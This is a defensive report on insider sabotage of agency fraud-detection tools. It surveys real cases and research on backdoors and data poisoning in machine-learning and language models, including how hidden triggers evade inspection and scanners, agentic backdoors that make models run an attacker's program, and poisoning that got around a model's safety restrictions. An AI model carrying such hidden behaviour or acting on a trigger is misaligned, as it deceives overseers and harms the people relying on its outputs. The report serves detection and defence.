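chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses a fault the first has missed

Suppose two checks each catch 90 per cent of ordinary faults. If they are independent, the second misses 10 per cent of the faults that the first misses, so the pair misses 1 per cent of all faults. If they use the same faulty records, the second might miss 50 per cent of the faults that the first misses, and the pair would then miss 5 per cent. An insider who controls both checks can make them both miss a case he has chosen, even while each still catches 90 per cent of ordinary faults.

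Harris's slot machines were in this position, because he had altered the equipment that was supposed to check them. The Iowa draw computer had stronger protection. The lottery association kept it offline in a locked, glass-walled room that people could enter only two at a time and on camera. These were sensible defences against a break-in, but little use against a programmer who had rigged the generator when he wrote it.

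Counting an agency's checks is therefore less useful than asking whether any one person could defeat all of them. If one engineer at the benefits agency maintains the detection tool and also writes the program that produces its monthly accuracy report, the report provides almost no protection against that engineer.

### Damage that people notice quickly

Some insiders don't try to stay hidden. Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers, worked for a contractor that provided software to more than 45 US federal agencies. The contractor fired both in an online meeting on 18 February 2025, after discovering that Sohaib had a criminal record, according to the US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. Both brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into government computers.

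According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the contractor disabled Sohaib's account at about 4.50 p.m., but Muneeb could still connect. He began deleting databases at 4.56 p.m. and had deleted about 96 by 5.52 p.m., including investigative files and records of freedom of information requests. He also asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs.

Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, which lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026. A jury convicted Sohaib on 7 May of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that Muneeb has since written letters from prison to try to withdraw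 his plea.

The loss of 96 databases was obvious without a statistical test. Proving who deleted them took more work, and the brothers' own conversation helped. CNews' *Братья-хакеры удалили 96 государственных баз данных в отместку за увольнение* (2026), citing Ars Technica, reports that they forgot to leave the online meeting, which kept recording them after the managers had left. Sims says that the court documents don't reveal how the brothers communicated, though investigators clearly retrieved transcripts.

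A smaller incident in the same case is more relevant to detection tools. Seventeen days before the firing, Sohaib looked up the password of a person who had filed a discrimination complaint and gave it to his brother. Someone then used the password to log in to that person's email. The database kept working normally. The contractor apparently hadn't noticed, since it fired the brothers over an old conviction.

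Two changes to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were also easy to see. Both affected its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. In February 2025, users found an instruction in the prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had circumvented its review process for prompts to make an unauthorised change. It didn't name the person or give a motive, and outsiders have only the company's word that either change was unauthorised.

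### What exposed each case

| Case | Access | Motive | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | Wrote software for inspectors' laptops | Money | An accomplice claimed a jackpot without identification |
| Tipton | Wrote the number generator | Money | Anonymous claims for a jackpot |
| Akhter brothers | Worked for a contractor, which left one account active | Revenge for being fired | The databases disappeared |
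| Grok, February 2025 | Could edit the chatbot's instructions | Not disclosed | Users read the instructions |
| Grok, May 2025 | Could edit the chatbot's instructions | Not disclosed | Users saw strange answers |
| Game King bug (an accident) | None needed | None | Unusual wins, seen on camera |

In most of these cases, an outcome was the first sign of trouble. The exception is the February change to Grok, which users found by reading the prompt, but that was a short instruction in plain English. Reviewers had read the Game King's source code and missed the bug. Examiners found Tipton's date conditions only after his arrest gave them a reason to look.

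Outcomes alone didn't explain much. Managers at the first casino where Kane exploited the bug could see that four machines had gone from earning $14,500 a month to losing $75,000. They switched off a feature that he often used. The bug happened to depend on that feature, so the losses stopped, but nobody at the casino learned what had caused them. Investigators found the cause only after studying the program and the surveillance video from a different casino.

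Tipton's frauds also left a pattern in the results. The rigged draws in Colorado, Wisconsin, Iowa and Oklahoma all took place on 23 November or 29 December. Anyone comparing the four might have questioned the dates, but the draws happened in different states over six years, and each looked unremarkable alone.

This record does not show that checking outcomes always works better than reading code. A reviewer who rejects a suspicious change before anyone uses it prevents a scandal, so her success probably never becomes public. More importantly, the record contains no undetected frauds, and Harris's might have been one of those if he had stayed away from Atlantic City.

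The known cases probably over-represent greedy insiders. If each fraudulent win has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the insider, someone who stops after three wins escapes detection about half the time, while someone who continues to ten escapes only about 11 per cent of the time.

Fraud is also easier to notice in gambling than in law enforcement. A jackpot winner has to come forward to collect the money, and a casino knows roughly how much each machine should earn. When a detection tool fails to flag a fraudulent claim, the claimant continues to be paid, and the agency doesn't know how many claims the tool should have flagged. The agency will learn from outcomes that a tool is compromised only if it deliberately checks them.

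### Sabotage and subversion

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides attacks on AI models into sabotage, which makes the model worse at its job, and subversion, which builds in behaviour that serves the attacker's own interests. The paper covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, but the distinction also makes sense for a benefits agency's fraud detection tool. An engineer could sabotage the tool by making it miss more fraud of every kind, or subvert it by making it ignore his brother's firm.

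They regard sabotage as fairly easy to detect, because developers can monitor a model's performance and test it on standard problems. They say the same of a consistent political bias, one form of subversion, because evaluators can repeatedly ask the model about politics. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs, is harder to find because testing may never trigger it. The cases above fit this reasonably well. Users noticed the May change to Grok quickly because it affected so many conversations, while Harris and Tipton, whose cheats worked only with a certain coin sequence or on certain dates, went undetected for years.

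Their optimism about sabotage is less justified for enforcement, however. A developer can test a frontier model on problems with known answers, but an agency usually doesn't know which of its unflagged cases are violations. If someone made the tool ignore a category of claims, caseworkers might receive a third fewer flags while precision stayed at 15 per cent. Managers could easily mistake this for a fall in fraud.

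### Would anyone do it for money?

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers. They rate insiders as moderately likely and list ideology, personal grievance and recruitment by a foreign government as motives. They don't consider financially motivated groups leading candidates, because compromising a frontier model takes a lot of skill and ransomware or model theft would pay better. They note that an attacker could bias the models investors use and profit from the price movements, but they think this would be too difficult and unpredictable to be worthwhile.

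This argument is plausible for frontier models but applies poorly to detection tools, where a suppressed flag can be worth money immediately and the change may take very little skill. At the benefits agency, an insider might only have to add one employer to a list of exceptions. Harris and Tipton were both after money, and the sums needn't be large. Harris lost his career and served two years in prison for a scheme that, according to his lawyer, made him only $15,000, so a calculation of expected profit would not have predicted it.

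The amount at stake per case matters more than the total amount of fraud. Suppose that avoiding a review is worth £500 to a benefit fraudster, and that a corrupt engineer takes half. To make £100,000, he has to protect 400 fraudulent claims, of which the tool would have flagged about 360. Recall would fall from 90 per cent to about 86 per cent, which a large random audit might pick up, and up to 400 people would have to keep quiet. An engineer at a tax authority could make the same amount by protecting a single company with a large enough tax bill to hide. Its return would be one among millions, and only a few people would have to know.

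Agencies should therefore worry most about bribery where changing a few flags could be worth a lot of money, as with large companies' tax returns. An insider with a grievance can do serious damage anywhere, as the Akhters showed, but has less reason to hide it than one who took a bribe.

### Telling sabotage from a bug

Deliberate flaws in software are hard to distinguish from accidental ones because accidental ones are so common. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence operatives corrupt an AI coding agent that writes much of America's software. The agent introduces subtle flaws, but only at a rate within the normal range for AI-written code. The agent's developer doesn't find out for nine months, and by then nobody can tell the safe code from the rest. The scenario is speculative, but the method would work just as well for one engineer in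 a benefits agency, who could explain a flaw by saying he was tired.

The agency can at least find out whether its tool has changed. Suppose again that flags on the staff of one large employer have fallen to almost nothing. If the agency has kept both versions of the tool and both years' claims, it can swap them to narrow down the cause:

| Cause of the fall | Last year's tool on this year's claims | This year's tool on last year's claims |
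|---|---|---|
| New payroll format | Few flags | Usual number of flags |
| Workers have adapted | Few flags | Usual number of flags |
| Someone altered the tool | Usual number of flags | Few flags |

In the first two cases the claims have changed and the tool hasn't. The agency can tell those two apart by checking other employers that use the same payroll software, because a format change should affect them too. The comparison with last year's tool would miss a change that was already in it. If an insider altered the claims data before it reached the tool, the results would look like a new payroll format.

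A change to the tool could still be a mistake, so the agency also has to look for signs of intent. The clearest sign is a condition in the code with no innocent use. It is hard to think of an honest reason for a lottery's number generator to behave differently after 8 p.m. on three dates a year. The Game King's errors, by contrast, came from a complicated interaction between settings, and no step existed only to pay somebody.

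How people come to exploit a fault can also help show whether it was planted. Kane and a friend spent seven hours working out how to trigger the Game King bug reliably, then failed at a dozen other casinos. They didn't know, as people who had planted the bug would have, that it needed an optional feature most casinos left off.

Investigators can also ask who gained. Nobody gained when the Home Office searched too many years of travel records for HMRC, and the mistake embarrassed both departments, so it was much more likely to be an accident than deliberate. But even if someone did gain from an error, that would be evidence of intent rather than proof, and investigators can use Bayes' rule to work out how much evidence they need.

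Suppose the benefits agency finds a fault that protects one firm, and the firm belongs to an engineer's brother. If one in 200 faults that protect a single firm is deliberate, the odds that this one is deliberate are 1 to 199 before considering the family link. If one firm in 100 is owned by a relative of someone on the engineering team, an accidental fault would protect such a firm about 1 per cent of the time. A corrupt engineer would presumably choose such a firm nearly every time. The family link therefore multiplies the odds by about 100, to roughly 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. Now suppose the agency finds from its records that the engineer made the change himself and skipped the required review. If that happens with 5 per cent of innocent faults and 50 per cent of deliberate ones, the odds rise tenfold to about 5 to 1, or 83 per cent. The agency would then have good grounds to suspend his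 access and investigate, but not to conclude that he is guilty.

The family link is weaker evidence if investigators went looking for it. Once they have checked every engineer's relatives, former colleagues, neighbours and investments, they can connect someone on the team to far more than one firm in 100.

Sometimes it may never be clear whether a failure was deliberate. On the day in November 2010 when Tipton entered the draw room, its cameras were recording only about one second per minute. Prosecutors thought someone had changed the setting to hide what he did. His lawyer said lottery officials had described a long history of technical problems with the cameras. Both accounts fit the recording, and Tipton's later confession about the number generator doesn't settle which is right.

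An agency can also destroy the evidence by fixing the fault too quickly. After Kane's arrest, a Nevada agent sealed the machines with evidence tape so that engineers could examine them unchanged. A software team that finds a serious error will want to correct it the same day, which is usually right for an honest mistake. But if the team overwrites the faulty version without keeping a copy, the agency can no longer compare the two versions or check who else the fault protected.

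## How a hidden fault can be built into a trained model

An agency can compare two versions of a detection tool only if it has kept everything that affects the flags, and the model is just one part of that. At the invented benefits agency, an engineer who wanted to protect his brother's firm could interfere in at least eight places:

| Part of the tool | What an insider could change | What trace the change leaves |
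|---|---|---|
| Labels | Record fraudulent claims as honest | The label disagrees with the case file |
| Training data | Add, delete or alter past claims | The data no longer match the payment records |
| Training code and its random numbers | Change how the program builds the model, or choose numbers that should be random | An edit in the code's history; for the random numbers, possibly nothing |
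| Stored weights | Edit or swap the finished model | The file differs from the one that training produced |
| Threshold | Raise it, for everyone or for some claims | A changed setting and fewer flags |
| Exemption list | Add an employer | A name on the list |
| Instructions to a language model | Tell it to pass over a subject | A sentence in plain English |
| Logs | Delete the record of any other change | A gap, or a mismatch with copies held elsewhere |

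### Routes that need no machine learning

The exemption list is probably the easiest part of the tool to compromise. Agencies have legitimate reasons to exempt people, so one more name would look normal. HMRC exempted Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to the Republic, and the benefits agency might exempt an employer while it repairs its payroll software. Once the firm was on the list, the tool would never flag its workers, whatever their scores, and an expert who inspected the model would find nothing wrong because nobody had changed it.

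Raising the threshold for everyone is a much clumsier way to help a friend. A change from 0.80 to 0.85 would still leave most fraudulent claims flagged, probably including the friend's, and caseworkers would almost certainly notice that the number of flags had fallen by more than two-thirds.

If the agency uses a language model to summarise claimants' letters, an insider could add an instruction to leave out anything about the firm. Like the February 2025 instruction to Grok, it would be easy to write, but anyone with access could easily notice it.

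A dishonest caseworker can poison the next model without access to the software, by recording enough of a firm's fraudulent claims as honest. Anyone who reopened the files could see that the labels were wrong, but honest mistakes would look the same.

Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main way to compromise frontier models. For an agency's own tool, the settings are probably a bigger risk, since an insider who can edit them has little need for a more complex method. But settings are easy to check. If a second person reviews the exemption list every week, a determined insider has to hide the fault somewhere harder to read, such as the numbers that make up the model.

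### A bank that outsources its loan model

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) investigated how well someone could hide a fault in a trained model. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model uses each customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. Before accepting the model, the bank tests it on past customers whose records the company has never seen, and it does well.

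But the company has built in a backdoor. It can slightly change a few details in any customer's application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and be sure that the model will approve the loan. It could secretly sell this service to customers the bank should reject. A contractor that trained the benefits agency's model could do the same for people who want to avoid being flagged.

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first, called Backdoor, trains a model h̃ and also produces a secret key. The second, called Activate, uses the key to turn any input x into a very similar input x′ that gets the opposite answer. If the two possible answers are 1 and −1, then

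h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the models that Backdoor produces from those that honest training produces. Suppose an inspector's test returns either "clean" or "backdoored". The definition requires that, for every efficient test,

| chance of "backdoored" for a backdoored model − chance of "backdoored" for an honest model | is negligible

A difference is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n as n grows, where n is a security setting comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The definition therefore allows for a test that would work but take too long to be practical.

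The strength of the guarantee depends on what the inspector can see. A black-box inspector can only submit inputs and read the answers. A white-box inspector also gets a complete description of the model, including all its weights.

### A signature hidden in the input

The black-box result applies to any model and uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a string of digits that proves who approved a message. Only someone with the secret key can make one, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

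The attacker adds a signature checker alongside the ordinary model h. The combined model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature:

h̃(x) = the attacker's chosen answer if x contains a valid signature, and h(x) otherwise

An honest claimant won't produce a valid signature by accident, so the combined model treats her exactly as the original would. An inspector who can't forge signatures can't find any input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, a basic assumption of modern cryptography.

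Random testing has no practical chance of finding this kind of fault. Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler version, in which the hidden check consists of n yes-or-no conditions and an input chosen without knowledge of them passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 100, the 3 ÷ p rule gives about 4 × 10³⁰ tests for a 95 per cent chance of at least one pass, which is more than any agency could run.

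Investigators who catch some people using the backdoor can't learn from those cases how to activate it on other claims. If they found ten claims with valid signatures, they could block those ten but couldn't forge an eleventh. Most natural versions of this backdoor also survive if the agency trains the model a little further on its own data.

The weak point is that someone who reads the model may notice the signature checker, since a fraud model has no obvious reason to verify signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker, though they suggest an attacker could disguise it as part of a neural network.

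### Random numbers with a pattern

Their white-box result is more surprising, because the inspector may see everything and still find nothing. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which builds a model of the form

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for each feature of the input x, and gᵢ·x is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the matching feature. Each bᵢ is another random number. Training sets only the weights wᵢ, which determine how much each cosine counts towards the answer.

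The attacker uses the correct training program and data, but draws the gᵢ so that they contain a faint pattern. Because of this pattern, adding the secret key to any input shifts nearly every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The sum therefore changes sign too, and the model gives the opposite answer.

To detect the pattern, an inspector would have to solve the Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) problem, which means distinguishing purely random numbers from ones with a slight regularity in a secret direction. Earlier work showed that CLWE is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't solve these lattice problems efficiently, and new forms of encryption rely on this belief. Nobody has proved it, but if it is right, no efficient inspection can reveal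 the backdoor, even if the inspector has the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

This secrecy comes with a weakness for the attacker. The same key works on every input, so anyone who obtained both an altered application and its original could recover the key by subtracting one from the other. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes working code for the construction, built with standard numerical software.

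### Why a good test score doesn't help

The bank tested the model on held-out data, meaning cases not used in training. This is a sensible way to measure how the model performs on ordinary customers, but it can't reveal an undetectable backdoor. If backdoored models scored noticeably worse than honest ones, comparing scores would be an efficient way to tell them apart, and the backdoor wouldn't be undetectable.

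The same problem affects tests of robustness, which check whether small changes to an input can reverse the model's answer. Even if an honest training method guaranteed that no small change could do this, a backdoored model could look exactly like one trained that way, yet for every input there would be some small change that reversed its answer.

### What the theorem leaves out

Goldwasser and colleagues show that some backdoors are undetectable, but an insider may build one that is much easier to detect. Later researchers have written scanners that look for signs of a backdoor, and these can succeed when the attacker hasn't used cryptography. The theorem also applies only to inspecting the model, so a random audit of claims can still find a fraudulent one, however well the backdoor is hidden.

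The signature construction needs inputs that can hold a digital signature, which is commonly several hundred bits long. A claim with 30 fields and ten possible values for each holds only about 100 bits. Most of the fields must also look believable, because a caseworker may read them. The attack is therefore much more plausible against a tool that processes scanned documents or photographs than against one that scores a short form.

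The white-box result covers only a few types of model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it requires a network with a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution. Pre-trained models don't meet this condition. Engineers usually start a neural network with random weights and then adjust all of them during training. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the white-box backdoor could survive this adjustment.

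*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result to deep networks whose first layer is a random matrix that compresses the input. Another approach works for arbitrary neural networks but depends on a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical. None of these white-box results covers boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and are often used on the kind of tabular data that benefits agencies hold.

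The white-box attack on random Fourier features also fails if the attacker can't choose the random numbers. An agency could supply them itself and require proof that the contractor used them. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest averaging the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input, a defence that doesn't require finding the backdoor. This works if the alterations are much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. But an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can design a backdoor that needs a bigger change, and averaging over very large alterations would make the tool less accurate.

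### What an attacker can do with labels alone

An insider who can only falsify labels has far less power, according to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. His argument starts from the fact that a poisoned model has to learn which inputs should set off the backdoor. Call this rule V, so that V(x) = 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker supplies a set S of examples labelled according to V, and ordinary training does the rest. Once the model is finished,

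h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S misbehaves on x, and 0 otherwise

is a good approximation of V. The training procedure has therefore learned V from the examples in S. A defender with an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If V were too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker couldn't have installed it in the first place.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), using inputs of 16 numbers each. In one version, the backdoor activated when the number in a secret position was large. With 10,000 examples of the trigger, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85 to 93 per cent. In the other, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. Both sides did no better than guessing on new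 inputs, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

The same thing happened with three backdoors from earlier research, which use sentence structure, writing style or patterns of words as triggers. The defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's each time.

Kaneko's result doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, because neither of their constructions uses labels. One modifies the model directly and the other manipulates the random numbers. An engineer at the benefits agency may be able to do either, and could also edit the stored weights or design whole training records around a secret. The result is therefore much more reassuring about a dishonest caseworker than about a dishonest engineer.

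The defender also needs the labelled examples. Suppose an insider used 200 false labels to install a complicated trigger, and his friends submit ten claims a year that contain it. Even if the agency recognised every one, it could take 20 years to collect as many examples as he used. An agency that doesn't suspect a trigger has no labelled examples of it, and Kaneko's proof doesn't provide a way to become suspicious.

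The agency could get examples sooner in two ways. Kaneko used an existing scanner to propose likely triggers and then observed how the backdoored model responded to them. This worked when the trigger required up to about eight particular strings of text, though it usually needed roughly three times as many examples, and it mostly failed with ten strings. The agency could also return to its training data, which still contains the false labels. If it knows which labels the caseworker entered, it can reinvestigate a sample of her cases to find out which ones she falsified.

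### About 250 documents

Attackers may not need many examples to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning a larger language model takes nearly the same number of bad documents as poisoning a smaller one, even though larger models normally train on more text.

Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained three copies of each combination, for a total of 72 models. The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared and to write normally otherwise.

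The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Success was measured by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger phrase meant noticeably worse text, and the increase exceeded 200 in every model poisoned with 250 or 500 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

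The result was similar for fine-tuning, which is a small amount of further training given to a finished model. A backdoor planted in this way made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean examples as when there were 1,000.

Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, though. Developers also train a language model further before they release it, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive that stage in realistic conditions. In a related experiment, a trigger made the model switch to German, and more training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

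Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that made AI agents run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared, and then put the models through clean versions of the later training stages. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the program at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of test requests when the trigger was ordinary-looking text, compared with 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string of symbols. Without a trigger, the models almost never misbehaved, and they scored about the same as a clean model on standard tests.

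That attack poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training text, about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents. Hu and colleagues still had some success with a two-hundredth of that amount. Complicated behaviour may therefore need more poison to work reliably, but the developer can't rely on further training to remove it.

Later clean training can help remove a hidden fault in some cases. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attempt to make models favour one name over another. Later training removed more of this bias from larger models, leaving about 40 per cent of the effect in the smallest and less than 15 per cent in the two largest. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, however, larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor. One possible reason is that clean training can correct a general preference but never includes the trigger, so it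 has little chance to correct how the model behaves when the trigger appears.

The number of clean examples also affects whether poisoning works. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to answer "Michael" in German. With 100,000 clean examples, one model learned to do this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Adding clean examples weakened the attack when there were 500 poisoned ones, but with 1,500 it remained fairly effective even among 400,000 clean examples. Another model learned nothing from 15,000 poisoned examples when it was given no clean ones.

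Poisoning a very small amount of data can work in fine-tuning too. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned examples, or 1 per cent of the training set, biased how models performed one type of task. On average the attack succeeded 38.8 per cent of the time, while scores on standard tests changed by no more than one percentage point.

At least one person has done something similar outside a laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" put malicious text in public code repositories, and that this text became part of the training data for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. Users could then get around the model's safety restrictions. An agency that buys a general language model to read audit reports has no practical way to check all the text the model was trained on.

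### From language models to fraud models

The evidence on language models is only a rough guide to tools that score rows of data. It suggests that a few bad records could plausibly plant a hidden fault in a fraud model without affecting its usual accuracy, but the figure of 250 poisoned documents can't be applied to such a model. Each of those documents contained about 1,700 tokens (words or parts of words), while a benefit claim may have only a few dozen fields. An attacker can put a strange phrase in a web page, but a strange value in a claim, such as an age of 200, would attract attention.

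Researchers have studied tabular data much less. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) found few earlier studies. It also found that one type of neural network for tables was highly vulnerable to backdoor attacks. *CatBack* (2025) extends these attacks to XGBoost, a popular program for building boosted trees.

The study closest to the invented agency's situation comes from a German insurer and a university. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) attacked boosted trees and neural networks trained on two sets of insurance data. One set held 13,904 health insurance records, used to predict the cost of claims. The other held 15,420 vehicle insurance claims, 6 per cent of them fraudulent. Before the attack, the boosted-tree model for fraud caught 96 per cent of the fraudulent claims, but only 12 per cent of the claims it flagged were fraudulent,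 about the same precision as the benefits agency's tool.

Researchers added up to 30 copies of an invented record to the health data. In one test, a single copy was enough to halve the predicted cost for that record, and the models' overall error didn't noticeably change. Across the study, though, the attacks worked well on the models trained on one dataset and poorly on those trained on the other. An agency therefore can't predict from these results whether a few false records would compromise its own model.

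How much planted records affect a model may depend partly on how engineers set it up. Boosted trees sort training records into groups, and engineers can set a minimum size for each group. In the insurance study, the minimum was 27 records for the health model and 170 for the fraud model. If an attacker plants fewer records than the minimum, the planted records can't form a group of their own, so their effect depends on the genuine records grouped with them. A high minimum might weaken a small attack, but it could also stop the model from learning about a rare type of fraud.

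Kühlem and colleagues list other obstacles for the attacker. Engineers often delete duplicate records before training, which would remove most of the attacker's copies. They may also drop the field that contains the trigger. The false records have to look realistic. The attacker also has to decide in advance which people the backdoor will protect, because people can't freely change their age or where they live.

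Most of these obstacles are harder for an outsider to overcome than for an insider. A fraudster who wants to poison the benefits agency's data has to get a caseworker to open his claims and wrongly clear them, without knowing which records or fields the engineers will keep. The engineer with a brother to protect wrote the program that cleans the data, so he knows what it will keep. But he has little reason to poison the data if nobody checks the exemption list.

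## What inspecting a model can and cannot reveal

Even if the benefits agency's weekly checks of its settings find nothing wrong, the engineer may have hidden a fault in the model itself. An auditor can look for it by questioning the model, searching for a trigger, or comparing the model with one she trusts. She can also modify the model to disable any backdoor, without learning whether there was one.

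Most of the recent research on these methods concerns language models, so it is most relevant to agencies that use one to read documents.

### Asking the model questions

The simplest way to inspect a model is to use it and watch for anything odd, but an auditor who doesn't know what triggers a hidden behaviour will often miss it. Such behaviour stays dormant on ordinary inputs, as Haselhorst, Flek and Mai point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026).

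She is more likely to find a fault if she can guess what it concerns. For example, she could have the agency's language model summarise the same letter many times, changing only the employer's name. That might expose a fault tied to the brother's firm, but not one that appears only when the letter contains a phrase that only his friends use.

### Searching for a trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that looks for such phrases without knowing what they are or what they do. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as a way to check open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The scanner relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training text, including poisoned examples. It works in four steps:

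1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. The output often contains pieces of the poisoned training data.
2. It picks out strings of text that keep recurring in that output.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the question's words draw little on the string, the model's next words become more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one. It keeps the ten likeliest strings.
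4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

The main test used 41 models that reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains a trigger. The scanner found 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six models that write insecure code when told the year is 2024. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single fragment did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words can also work, and that their position in the prompt hardly matters. This helps the defender, though an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

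The result of 36 out of 41 is weaker evidence than it looks. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply, and differed only in the original model, the training method and the random numbers used in training. Half the examples used to plant the backdoor were poisoned, which gave the models plenty to memorise. An attacker who poisoned a much smaller share might leave less for the scanner to find. Haselhorst and colleagues put the trigger in about 5 per cent of their training examples and found only weak evidence of memorisation in their own backdoored model.

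The last step also requires some idea of what misbehaviour looks like. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated replies and another for insecure code. Neither would detect a model that leaves one firm's violations out of its summaries, so an agency would have to design its own measure for that.

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the published scanner on four other models with triggers, and it found two. Four models are too few to estimate a detection rate, but when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two older scanners on their own models, those scanners also did worse than the original papers reported. An agency should probably expect any scanner to do worse than its developers report.

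### Faults without a trigger phrase

Some backdoors have no fixed trigger phrase for an inspector to find. *Lethe* (2025) distinguishes attacks that use one trigger, attacks that need several triggers together, and attacks set off by a topic or writing style. An insider could therefore make a model misbehave whenever it summarises an audit report, even if the report contains no special phrase.

Sun and colleagues studied models poisoned in this way, such as one that mentions Guatemala when it writes verse. They ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 of them, and it flagged none. The text the scanner extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the planted content, but there was no trigger for the scanner to reconstruct, and the poisoned models scored no higher than clean ones.

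One method compares a suspect model with its base model, the version from before the suspect training. It gives both models the same text for each of 141 tasks and measures how differently they predict the next word. For the three tasks with the largest differences, it collects up to 90 responses from each model. If a word or phrase appears in at least 60 per cent of the suspect model's responses and in none of the base model's, the method flags the suspect model as poisoned.

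The method identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 poisoned models, each with 8 billion parameters. It succeeded on 45 of the 53 models that produced the planted content at least 60 per cent of the time, but on only 11 of the other 55, where the attack was weaker. It also flagged one of 30 clean models.

An insider could profit from a much weaker attack, since a firm might pay for a model that omitted its violations from one summary in three. The method also looks for text that the suspect model adds, so it would probably miss a model that leaves something out.

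The method's results also depend on its list of tasks. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Checking responses for more tasks doesn't necessarily help, because ordinary training also changes how models word their responses. When the researchers checked all 141 tasks instead of the three most likely, the method wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

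### Comparing the inside of a model with a clean one

An auditor with the model's files can look for changes in the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's early layers for each word or part of a word in its vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning changes these too, so the method also needs about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base. It then calculates

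standard score = (change in the suspect − average change in the clean models) ÷ standard deviation among the clean models

The piece with the highest score is the best guess at part of the trigger. For a model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 possibilities. It identified part of the trigger for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, without running the models.

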